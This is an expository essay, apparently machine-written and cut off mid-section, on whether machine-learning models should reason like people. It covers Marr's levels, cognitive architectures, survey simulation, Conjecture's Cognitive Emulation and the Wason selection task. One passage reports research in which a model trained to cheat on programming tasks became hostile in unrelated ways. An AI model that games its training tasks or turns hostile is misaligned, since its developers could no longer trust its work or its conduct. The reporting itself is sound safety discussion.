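# Human-likeness as a target for machine-learning models

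## What it means for a model to be human-like

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, which adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a set of examples. Most people who build such models want good results and care little how the model reaches them. Some researchers, many of them with a background in cognitive science, also want models to be "human-like", meaning that they reach their results as people do, or at least succeed, fail and hesitate where people do. Their aim is partly to understand the human mind and partly to build software whose behaviour people can anticipate.

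Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish "human-like" from "human-level", a term it is easily confused with. A human-level system does a task at least as well as people do, by any method. A human-like system resembles people in its answers, errors and uncertainty, and may well score lower than they do. It can also resemble them in the process that produces its answers.

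A system can far exceed human performance at a task without being human-like, as a pocket calculator does at addition. Suppose a hundred adults add 34,957 and 70,764 in their heads. They will take a while and their answers will vary. A few will be off by exactly 100 because they forgot to carry a one, and some will admit to guessing. The calculator shows 105,721 at once, every time, with almost none of this human pattern. A program that paused over long sums, occasionally dropped a carry, and reported less confidence when there was more to carry would be much worse at addition than the calculator but more human-like.

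Which property matters depends on the task. Ying and colleagues note that copying human errors may do harm when a model is proving theorems or predicting protein structures. There is no agreed standard outside human judgement for whether a joke is funny or an act is permissible, so for those questions the target is the spread of people's answers.

Neither term has to do with manner. A chatbot with a first name, a warm voice and a habit of typing "hmm" has a human tone, but tone is easy to produce. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, could sound like a therapist by picking out keywords in what users typed and turning their statements back into questions. A cognitive model, meaning a formal or computational hypothesis about how people produce their behaviour, can be very human-like even if it outputs only button presses and reaction times.

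### Marr's three levels

A model can be human-like in different respects, and researchers usually distinguish them using a framework from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires knowing what problem it solves and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical form it takes. His example was a supermarket cash register.

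A cash register adds prices instead of multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers think is fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The bill should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or if they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should bring the money back. These conditions define addition mathematically, whatever notation or machinery carries it out. Marr used the term "computational level" for this kind of account, which covers what a system does and why.

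The next level down is representation and algorithm. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary or as XXXVII, and each notation makes some facts obvious and others hard to see. Powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The choice of notation limits the choice of procedure. Cash registers usually add as schoolchildren do, using decimal digits, working from the right and carrying a one when a column passes nine.

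The lowest level is the implementation, the physical system that carries out the algorithm, and different systems can carry out the same one. Marr observed that a child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as a cash register's transistors, and two programmers once built an unbeatable tic-tac-toe machine out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

A model can resemble people at the computational, algorithmic, or implementation level without resembling them at the other two. At the computational level, a human-like model solves the problem people solve. At the algorithmic level, it uses similar internal representations and steps. Research on representational alignment, the degree to which a model's internal states group and separate things as people do, concerns this level. At the implementation level, a human-like model would run on hardware that works like nerve cells,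 which engineers of brain-inspired chips aim to build.

Marr mentions that pocket calculators, unlike general-purpose computers, mostly did arithmetic directly in decimal. A calculator may therefore use the same notation as a ten-year-old, and perhaps the same carrying procedure, but it is made of completely different material and never loses a carry. Whether it is human-like depends on the level at which the two are compared.

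It is possible, though difficult, to tell from a system's behavior which algorithm it uses. In 1976 and 1979, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two procedures by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes to perceive depth, both based on the same theory of what the brain had to compute. Experiments on human perception ruled out the first and supported the second as roughly the one people use. Such experiments work because different algorithms fail in different ways when conditions get hard or information is missing. This is a good reason to study errors, which often differ between algorithms even when the correct answers look much the same.

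Behaviour does not fit neatly into one level of Marr's scheme. Ying and colleagues place behavioural likeness closest to the computational level, because it concerns inputs and outputs. But they count error patterns as part of behaviour, and Marr used error patterns as clues to the algorithm. Behaviour mostly reflects the problem being solved when the case is easy, but starts to reflect the procedure used to solve it as the system nears its limits.

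### Functional and structural models

Cognitive modellers express the same worry by distinguishing functional from structural models, according to what the designers set out to copy. A functional model reproduces the inputs and outputs of the human ability. A structural model also reproduces the parts and steps of its internal organisation, and the limits on them. Lieto (2022), in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, traces the functional approach to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who proposed in 1960 that a mental state is defined by its role in relation to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Some AI researchers drew the radical conclusion that a program equivalent to the mind in its broad organisation and its inputs and outputs would explain the mind. Lieto disagrees, and argues that although IBM's Watson answered quiz questions and DeepMind's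 AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman standard, neither explains anything about how people do those things.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, extend the verdict to today's language models and compare them to aeroplanes, which fly by mechanisms unlike a bird's. They warn against the "ascription fallacy" of taking human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms, and then explaining the machine's output with a theory psychologists developed for people.

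The warning is sound, but the aeroplane example does little to support the stronger claim that functional models explain nothing. Marr also wrote about bird flight, and argued that studying feathers alone will never explain it because one needs to understand aerodynamics first. The same aerodynamics applies to aeroplanes. We may therefore learn something from a functional model about the problem people face, while learning almost nothing about the procedure they use to solve it.

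Two systems can produce very similar outputs while working differently inside. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gives the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities, so its answers were slightly off. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact reading for pi, but it could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two apart. The computer would then match the analyser's whole distribution of answers, including its errors. Lieto grants that a system whose errors and response times match people's has likewise passed a harder test than accuracy, but may still resemble them only in function.

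Whether a system is human-like is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system with no genuine cognitive processing could produce human-like outputs. He also imagined Martians whose minds differ from ours as if by a series of engineering decisions. For example, one species might reason directly in the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. It would be odd to conclude from such a difference that the Martians don't think, so an unfamiliar internal design does not show that a system lacks intelligence.

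Researchers must also decide how much human structure a model should copy. In a 1979 remark that Da Pelo and colleagues quote, the Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described the problem with both extremes. A model with no restrictions is a bare Turing machine, the abstract computer that can carry out any computation, and because it can fit any behaviour, it explains none. If every possible restriction is imposed, the result is a whole human being, who is no easier to understand than the original. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener had similarly joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, or better still the same one.

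Useful models lie between the functional and structural extremes, so the modeller has to choose a level of description and impose constraints there. A model of mental arithmetic, for example, might have a small working memory and carry digits from right to left, without representing neurons. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, treat "functional" and "structural" as the ends of a range, along which models explain more or less of the human case. The constraints have to come from a theory of how people think, so anyone who disputes the theory will also dispute how the models are ranked.

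### Learning from human text

Most of the current argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters, trained to predict text. The training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software compares this with the token that did. The quantity it tries to make small is

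loss = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it),

summed over the training text. If the network gives the actual next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.69 to the loss (in natural logarithms); at 0.9 it adds about 0.11. A method called backpropagation works out how each parameter contributed to the loss, and the software nudges all of them in the direction that reduces it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

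This first stage is called pre-training. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of data, such as well-written answers to questions. Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and the training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

A model that accurately predicts text written mostly by people need not work as people do. The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so any internal procedure that produces the same probabilities gets the same loss. Da Pelo and colleagues describe this as underdetermination, meaning that many different internal organisations can implement the same mapping from inputs to outputs. Text is also a poor record of thinking; a printed sum, for example, gives the total but leaves out the carrying. And because the training text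 mixes the work of millions of writers, a model that predicts it well has had to cover far more than any one of them knew.

Models also differ from people in how they learn, though this is disputed. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) finds no convincing evidence that networks of living neurons use backpropagation. It also cites work suggesting that predictive coding, in which a system keeps correcting its own predictions, may approximate backpropagation. Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison further, because a checker that rewards correct answers does so whether or not a person would have reached them the same way.

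Language models may work the way people do on some tasks. The easiest way to predict what people write may be to compute something close to what they compute, and reproducing their characteristic mistakes might require a process that tends to make the same mistakes. Training on human data makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers have to test each task separately and state the level at which they are comparing the model with people.

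### The aim since 1950

Researchers have wanted to make machines human-like since the field began. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing left tone of voice and appearance out of the test. He wanted the answers typed so that voices would give nothing away, and he saw little point in making a thinking machine look human with artificial flesh.

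In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105,621, having forgotten to carry from the tens to the hundreds. Turing expected a machine built for the game to make such mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. Such a machine would be human-like only in its answers. Turing also recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but set it aside because it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. In the same paper he also proposed simulating a child's mind and then educating it, an idea closer in spirit to much later work.

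Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, tried to model the process of human thinking itself. In the title of their 1961 report, they called their General Problem Solver "a program that simulates human thought". The program compared the present state of a problem with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon then compared its steps with what people said while solving the same problems aloud. Lieto traces the logic of this method to the cyberneticists of the 1940s. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the mechanism behind some behaviour, builds a machine that embodies it and runs the machine under the conditions the people faced. How well the machine's behaviour matches theirs is evidence for or against the hypothesis.

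Cognitive architectures applied that method to the whole mind. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processing rules that a modeller reuses for every task, hoping that one design will account for many kinds of behaviour. The best known are ACT-R, which John Anderson developed, and Soar, which John Laird described in a 2012 book. Dietrich and colleagues count both among the most visible and best-funded projects in the history of AI, and note that their makers openly aimed to replicate parts of human intelligence.

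By then most of AI had turned to pursuing results by any means, human-like or not. In *Computational models and empirical constraints* (1978), Pylyshyn had treated the difference between AI and the simulation of thought as little more than one of research style. That view became harder to defend once neural networks began to excel at tasks people find difficult while learning in ways people plainly do not.

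*Building machines that learn and think like people* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) did most to revive the aim of making models human-like in the age of deep learning. Neural networks had by then equalled or beaten people at some object recognition, video games and board games, but Lake and colleagues argued that they still differed from people in what they learned and how they learned it. In their view, people think mainly by building models of the world, including its causes, to explain it, whereas the networks of the day recognised patterns to make predictions. They proposed a set of "core ingredients" that a more human-like machine would need.

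Listing the components of human-like intelligence presupposes some agreement about what human intelligence is. Dietrich and colleagues complain that researchers often define it as whatever most humans have, and seldom say whether it includes motivation and emotion. They add that nobody yet knows how it works, either as an algorithm or in the brain. On that view, researchers can easily recognise a failure to build a human-like machine but would struggle to recognise a success.

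## Why some researchers want models to reason like people

Dietrich and colleagues find four motives behind the long effort to build minds like ours, and think none of them is a good enough reason. Some people want company in the universe, some want the challenge, some hope to learn how people think, and some want machines to take over dangerous or expensive work. Researchers who defend human-likeness today usually argue for something narrower. They want to explain the mind, train models on less data, make them easier to work with, use them as stand-ins for people in studies, or keep them safe. These purposes call for different kinds of likeness, so a model that serves one could be useless for another.

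### Explaining the human mind

The scientific argument assumes that human thinking is some kind of mechanism. A machine with the same ability is then a candidate for that mechanism, and researchers can stop it, open it up and alter it in ways they cannot with a person. Building such machines should therefore help to explain how people think, but only if the machines resemble people at the algorithmic level.

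Dietrich and colleagues reply that "emulation is not explanation". They think the argument gets the flow of information backwards, because it assumes that engineers can replicate an extraordinarily complex system without knowing how it works. A person can light a fire without knowing any chemistry, but must still know that sticks burn and rocks don't. In their view, nobody could build a human-level intelligence by chance and then take it apart to find out how people work. They trace the mistake to behaviourism after the Second World War, when many scientists thought that only a description of what a system does mattered. When AI researchers turned to neural networks in the 1980s, they used a simplified neuron based on a 1943 design and left out the cognitive neuroscience of their own day. So researchers should not expect even a very successful network, such as the protein-structure program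 AlphaFold, to reveal anything of interest about human cognition.

Even in developmental robotics, a possible counterexample, knowledge still passes from the study of children to the design of robots. Engineers in this field build robots that learn in stages, as infants do, and they start from what psychologists already know about children.

Part of this reply is now out of date. The developers of language models did build systems with a wide range of human abilities while knowing little about how either the systems or people produce them. Chandra Sripada suggested in August 2026 that language models and people may have converged on some of the same principles of intelligent cognition. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, likewise thinks that modern models may help us understand the mind. If they are right, studying how a model works could be informative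 after all, though only for abilities where models and people really do work alike. Understanding ELIZA didn't explain how people converse, because ELIZA relied on a keyword trick.

A model can also help science, more modestly, without working internally as people do. If a theorist claims that no learner could pick up grammar from examples alone, a network that does so refutes the claim as stated. The theorist can still reply that children need far fewer examples.

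### Learning from few examples

A central point in Lake and colleagues' 2017 case for human-like machines was that people can learn from much less experience than models need. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. A network called DQN trained on about 924 hours of play, while a professional games tester practiced for two hours. DQN still reached less than a tenth of the tester's level.

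"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2017) argues that people learn quickly because of the knowledge they bring to a new task, and that the neural networks of the time brought almost none. Machines with the same knowledge should therefore learn about as fast and adapt as easily. Part of this knowledge is intuitive physics. Infants already expect a solid object to keep existing when it is hidden and not to pass through other solid objects. Another part is intuitive psychology, the assumption that other people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches someone avoid the birds in the video game Frostbite can work out that birds are dangerous without being hit by one.

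Lake and colleagues also wanted machines to build causal models, which represent how a thing came about as well as what it looks like. Compositionality, the ability to make new ideas out of familiar parts, would let a machine reuse what it already knew. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a program that combined the two by treating each handwritten character as a sequence of pen strokes and reusing strokes it had encountered before. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, the program had to pick the same character out of twenty. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people.

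This calls for human-like representations and learning, again at the algorithmic level, but only as a means to an end. Someone who just wants a model that learns from little data should accept any method that works, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into AI tends to do worse in the long run than general methods that use more computation.

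Later models largely support Sutton's view. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which could learn many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had built intuitive physics or causal models into it. Compositionality also proved learnable. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake himself and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary network on a long series of small made-up languages. The network then combined new words about as systematically as people did and made some of the same mistakes.

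GPT-3's ability to learn quickly from its prompt weakens the 2017 paper's argument less than it might seem to. Lake and colleagues cared that a learner had the ingredients early, but did not insist that engineers build them in by hand. A network might have acquired its own versions, and checking would require looking inside it. GPT-3 also learned quickly from its prompt only after much slower learning from some 300 billion tokens of text. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, took 100 million words as a generous estimate of what a child has heard by early adolescence. At three-quarters of a word per token, GPT-3 had over two thousand times as much.

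Results on Atari games are similarly mixed. EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, beat the human reference score on the median game after two hours of play on each. It learned a model of each game and planned with it, an approach close to what Lake and colleagues had recommended, but it learned the model from scratch. On Frostbite itself, it still scored far below the human player.

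### Working with people

Another argument is that machines that reason like people would make better partners. People work well together when each can predict what the other will do, and they usually make these predictions by assuming that the other person reasons roughly as they do. A machine that did reason that way would be easier to predict. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*. They want "thought partners" that meet three conditions: the system understands the person, the person understands the system, and both understand the world in similar enough terms to work on it together.

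There is some evidence that people apply expectations formed on each other to language models, and that this can mislead them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations after seeing one answer to a question. Someone who sees a correct answer to a hard physics question will usually expect a correct answer to an easy one. Language models often fail to meet that expectation. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted the more capable models on questions those models got wrong.

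This argument requires models to behave like people, above all in which questions they find hard, but it does not obviously require the same inner steps. It also conflates reasoning like a person with having a good model of how people reason. A system may have such a model without reasoning that way itself. For example, a calculator for schoolchildren could detect that an answer is off by exactly 100 and point to the forgotten carry, without ever making that mistake itself. The partners that Collins and colleagues propose would likewise build explicit models of their users, and are meant to make up for human limitations.

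Too much likeness would spoil the partnership. Suppose a person and the model that checks their work each get one case in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in a hundred. If they make exactly the same errors, both will be wrong in one case in ten and the check is useless. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of autopilots, which are useful because their attention doesn't wander as a pilot's does. People have also long worked with partners whose minds are quite unlike theirs. Handlers of search-and-rescue dogs, for example, learn what their dogs can do and don't need them to think like people.

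Dietrich and colleagues want machines to resemble people in one respect, by being good team members. A system should recognize when a problem is too hard for it, identify whom to ask, and explain why it needs help. This requires some understanding of other minds, including their weaknesses. They distinguish this teamwork from the way scientists use AlphaFold, where a person sets the goal and returns later for the answer. That works only when someone can specify the goal completely in advance. In creative work, the person and the machine may need to agree on intermediate goals as they go.

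### Standing in for people

Researchers and companies also want models that behave as people would, so that they can try out a survey, a public-health message or a new product before paying people to take part. If a model answers as people would, researchers can learn something about people from its answers. Models are cheap and quick to query, so they could help with studies that would otherwise be too slow, expensive or risky to run.

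Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. People don't answer the same survey identically twice, so the researchers also had the participants repeat it two weeks later, and calculated

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the model matched) / (share the person repeated).

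If a person repeated 80% of their answers when asked again and the model matched 68%, the score would be 68/80, or 0.85. That was about the average score on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

A model used in place of survey respondents has to match the share of people who give each answer, because it could get the average right and still mislead. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer as various Americans rating political and social groups. The averages came close to those from real surveys, but the simulated people's answers varied too little, the relations between their traits and opinions were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later.

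Simulations of people are most useful where no human data exists yet, but without that data nobody can check them. A company testing a familiar kind of advertisement can compare the model with past campaigns, but for something quite new it has to assume that whatever made the model match people before will still work. Some researchers hope to make that assumption more reliable by training on results from many psychology experiments, as the makers of the Centaur model did.

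### Safety through familiar reasoning

Conjecture, a London start-up that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022 to work on AI safety, made the most ambitious argument for human-likeness. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed that developers stop training ever larger networks to do everything and instead build systems that are good at tasks such as chess for the same reasons people are. The goal was a system whose abilities people could predict and limit. Conjecture did not claim that such a system would share human values, and thought that limiting a system was much easier than giving it the right aims.

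Some researchers argue that people have long experience of what human-level minds can do, and that laws and institutions work tolerably well because they assume those limits. A system built from human-like steps, each of which its builders understand, would stay within the same limits, and its builders would know if it exceeded them. They conclude that such a system would be safer than one whose abilities its developers discover only after release, as happened with GPT-3. Conjecture's proposed test is whether any organisation that relies on people could replace some of them with emulations without drastically changing how it behaves.

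Conjecture wanted systems to follow humanlike reasoning steps, without simulating neurons. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as its results matched what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for went on in the background. This differs from the older idea of uploading, or copying a particular person's brain into a computer. Conjecture wanted a system that people could trust because they could read it. An upload would be as hard to read as the brain, though people might still trust it because they trusted the person and the copying.

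Conjecture hoped to remove an obstacle it called "Magic", meaning computation that works without anyone knowing why. Most modern machine learning counts as Magic, and so does much human intuition. Conjecture accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, and proposed to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It compared this approach to Rust, a programming language that prevents a whole class of memory errors by default and makes programmers mark any code where they turn this protection off.

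Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) described a more practical plan, in which the company would break human reasoning into explicit parts and build a library of small programs for human-level tasks, using language models sparingly. Users could read how the system was solving a problem and correct it. The company would not build autonomous agents or attempt superintelligence. A person could still misuse such a system, and Conjecture said it intended to shift the danger from misalignment to misuse.

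Readers of the February proposal objected almost at once. Several argued that people are not a good model of safety because they are hard to interpret, hard to argue out of their beliefs, and can run a company recklessly. Defenders answered that a developer could read and edit the connections in an emulation, wipe its memory, and run it through the same test a thousand times, none of which is possible with a human brain.

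Others pointed out that a human-level system doesn't stay human-level when it runs a thousand times faster or is copied thousands of times. It is already unclear whether a program that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, has abilities within the human range. But a single emulation running at human speed would do little that a company couldn't get by hiring someone. More speed or more copies would make emulations more useful, but the proposal's safety depends on limiting both.

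One commenter, a chess player of roughly average club strength, raised what I think is a conflict within the proposal. The player looked only a few moves ahead and said that good moves mostly came from an intuition that nobody can put into words or teach. AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, seemed to this player to work in much the same way. If this account is right, a faithful emulation of a human chess player would contain a large amount of Magic, and a version without the Magic would no longer be good at chess for human reasons. In tasks that depend on skilled judgement, making a model more human-like may therefore make it harder to follow.

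Three outsiders raised further problems in *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*. They asked how understanding a system now would help anyone forecast what it could do later. Complete knowledge of a two-year-old's brain would reveal what the child can do today, but not what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. They also questioned the claim that people are easy to "retarget", or give a new goal. Conjecture had mentioned speedrunners, who put enormous effort into finishing a video game a little faster. The three replied that it is very hard to change what an equally intelligent and powerful neighbour wants, and that pressure usually changes only the neighbour's strategy. They also asked whether the approach could compete with ordinary training or would need governments to forbid the alternative.

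*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* described the design as a set of interpretable modules, each with limited intellect. As another reader had noted, dividing a system into modules does not by itself make it interpretable, so interpretability has to be shown for each design. Outsiders had little to examine because Conjecture was withholding most technical details, as it thought other companies were racing towards dangerous systems. Conjecture welcomed the questions, which came from three outsiders, and said it planned to answer them within a couple of weeks. A commenter later asked whether it still planned to answer.

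Events confirmed the objection about timing more than any other. One sympathetic commenter guessed that the project would take ten to fifteen years and that mainstream machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. In December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out five phases of work, starting with basic software infrastructure and the design of a new kind of programming language and ending with Cognitive Emulation. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Conjecture may have closed for reasons unrelated to its idea, but the large trained networks it hoped to replace kept improving much faster than its alternative, and by November 2026 one of them had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

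### Assistants with a human-like character

AI companies have since made a related argument about the networks they already train. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains why the company gives Claude values of its own instead of training it only to obey. One reason is that people have experience with human-like minds and very little with alien ones, so Anthropic is wary of moving further from human-like minds than it needs to. Anthropic does not ask Claude to think of itself as a person, and encourages it to work out what concepts such as memory and continuity mean for an entity of its own kind.

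Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) gives a theory of why human psychology might apply to models. In pre-training, a network learns to imitate the many characters in human text. Later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. If this is right, developers should ask what each piece of training implies about the assistant's character. Researchers had found that a model trained to cheat on programming tasks also became hostile in unrelated ways, as if training had selected the sort of character who cheats. When they told the model during training that they wanted it to cheat, the hostility largely went away. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

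Here the model resembles people in that a change in one trait predicts changes in others. That is useful to a developer who cannot test every situation. But Da Pelo and colleagues' warning about the ascription fallacy also applies, because a theory that fits people may fit the machine only on the surface. In 2023 Leahy described the training that makes chatbots agreeable as putting a smiling mask on something alien. Anthropic leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character accounts for, and whether the network could have aims outside it. The cheating result is good evidence that thinking in terms of character can predict what training will do, but it doesn't settle what underlies that character.

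### The case against the aim

Some critics object to human-likeness as a goal, however well a project goes. One complaint is that a faithful copy of human thinking includes its faults. Dietrich and colleagues point out that people have failed for generations to solve problems they plainly recognise, such as living together in peace. People are also very resistant to evidence against what they already believe. An AI adviser could help with this only to the extent that it doesn't share the weakness. Dietrich and colleagues add that groups of people have a long record of enthusiastically following immoral leaders, and that a society that had stopped doing so might hardly seem human to us.

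This objection is strong against copying people in every respect, but weaker against the narrower arguments. A simulation of voters ought to include their prejudices, just as a flight simulator ought to include storms. Those prejudices become a problem when the same model is also used to give advice.

Dietrich and colleagues also argue that a machine with a human-like psychology might suffer. They consider the ability to register stress basic to any psychology, even that of bacteria. A mind like ours could also imagine future events and be distressed by them in advance, and would probably fear death. They therefore compare building such a machine out of curiosity to having a baby out of boredom. A climber who attempts Everest takes the risk personally, but here the machine would bear it. They say that building one to do unpleasant jobs would amount to building a slave. They expect university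 ethics boards to step in well before anyone succeeds.

The argument about suffering depends on how much of human psychology the builders copy. A program that sometimes forgets to carry a digit, as people do, need not be able to feel dread. Dietrich and colleagues believe that motivation is part of human intelligence, in which case a full copy would have to include it. Conjecture assumed that emotions and desires could largely be separated from reasoning. Neither side has shown that it is right. A machine quite unlike us might also suffer, and avoiding human-likeness would then only make its suffering harder to recognise.

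The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that machines that imitate what workers do can replace them, and that workers then lose wages and bargaining power. People who lose economic power tend to lose political power too, and can then do little to change the outcome, which is the trap. Machines that let people do new things keep those people indispensable and create more value. Brynjolfsson imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no vaccines or aircraft.

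Brynjolfsson is concerned more with cheap human-level ability than with human-likeness. An employer can replace a bookkeeper with a system that works nothing like one, and would prefer a system that doesn't make a bookkeeper's mistakes. So the Turing Trap is a good reason to care about which tasks developers automate, but little reason to prefer a nonhuman method to a human one.

Drawing on Brynjolfsson, Dietrich and colleagues propose aiming for the best combination of a human intelligence and some other intelligence, which might be a notebook, a colleague or an AI system. They say engineers have mostly succeeded this way already, by building machines for necessary jobs that people do badly, such as long calculations and repetitive work. They expect machines to take over driving too, because human drivers are distracted and ignore the rules. They question the point of recreating human intelligence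 when humans are not in short supply.

### Likeness of process and predictable behaviour

How much a model's inner process matters depends largely on whether someone needs to rely on the model outside the conditions they have tested. Two programs might reproduce human mistakes on five-digit sums equally well, even though one looks up how often people get each kind of sum wrong and the other has a small working memory and sometimes loses a carry. The lookup program has no basis for predicting the mistakes people would make on eight-digit sums, or while someone is talking in the background. The program with the small memory does make a prediction in these cases, and it may be right for the same reason that it was right before.

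The scientific argument always requires a model to have a human-like reasoning process, since that process is what researchers want to explain. Researchers who use models to simulate people need only matching behaviour when their questions are close to ones people have already answered. The further they go beyond those questions, the more they depend on the model's process being human-like too. The same is true for developers of an assistant with a human-like character, who want to know how it will act in situations they never tried.

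A working partner has to be predictable, and people can learn to predict something very different from themselves if it behaves consistently. A model doesn't need to resemble people to learn from few examples if another method works. Conjecture asked for a human process, but most of the safety it hoped for would have come from people being able to follow the steps and limit what the system could do. People can follow the steps of a long division written out in full or a computer program with clear comments, but not those of a grandmaster's intuition, even though it is human.

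## Rival accounts of how people reason

A developer who wants a model to reason as people do needs a description of how people reason, and psychologists have several that conflict. Their disagreement is easiest to follow on one puzzle, the selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if one side shows a vowel, the other side shows an even number. A participant has to name every card that must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true, and no others.

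Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so the logically correct cards to turn over are the A and the 7. The K is irrelevant, and so is the 4, because the rule does not require an even number to have a vowel behind it.

Few people answer this way. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, quote results from 1970 in which 46% of people chose A and 4, 33% chose A alone, 7% chose A, 4 and 7, and only 4% chose A and 7. They also pooled the results of 34 versions of the task, with 845 participants. On average, 89% turned over the A, 62% the 4, 25% the 7 and 16% the K.

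### Why people choose A and 4

Philip Johnson-Laird proposed in *Mental Models* (1983) that people reason by imagining possibilities, without using rules of logic. Someone who hears the card rule first pictures a card with a vowel and an even number, and only vaguely notes that other cards could exist. In *Deduction* (1991), Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne applied this idea to the selection task. On their account, people consider the cards in their picture, so they turn the A and often the 4. To choose the 7, they would have to fill in the other possibilities until they noticed the one the rule excludes, a vowel with an odd number. Each extra possibility takes up working memory, so most people stop early.

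A human-like model built on this theory would represent a few possibilities at a time and have little memory for storing them. Like people, it would do better when the content brought the forbidden card to mind. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) cites a 1970 experiment in which the rule was reworded to say that a card could not have a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other. Almost 80% of people then chose correctly.

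Jonathan Evans suggested a simpler explanation, that people may just pick the cards the rule mentions, a habit he called matching bias. To test this, he put a "not" into the rule: if there is a vowel on one side, there is not an even number on the other. Now a vowel with an even number would break the rule, so A and 4 is the right answer. Someone looking for cases that confirm the rule should switch to A and 7. About 60% of people stay with A and 4, and so answer correctly without having reasoned any better than before.

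Evans built matching into a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, unconscious process and a slow, deliberate one. The fast process draws attention to some cards and away from others. The slow process can overrule the fast one, but usually just finds reasons for its choice. On this theory, a human-like model needs both processes, with the fast one usually determining the answer. New content would change the model's answer by changing which cards seemed relevant. As Sperber and colleagues object, Evans never defined relevance precisely, which makes it hard to predict the effect of new content.

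Oaksford and Chater argue that people who choose A and 4 are making a sensible choice. They treat the task as a small scientific investigation, in which a good investigator turns the card expected to reduce uncertainty the most. They measure uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h),

summed over the hypotheses h. There are two hypotheses here. Either the rule holds, or letters and numbers have nothing to do with each other. If both are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The expected information gain of a card is the uncertainty before turning it minus the average uncertainty afterwards.

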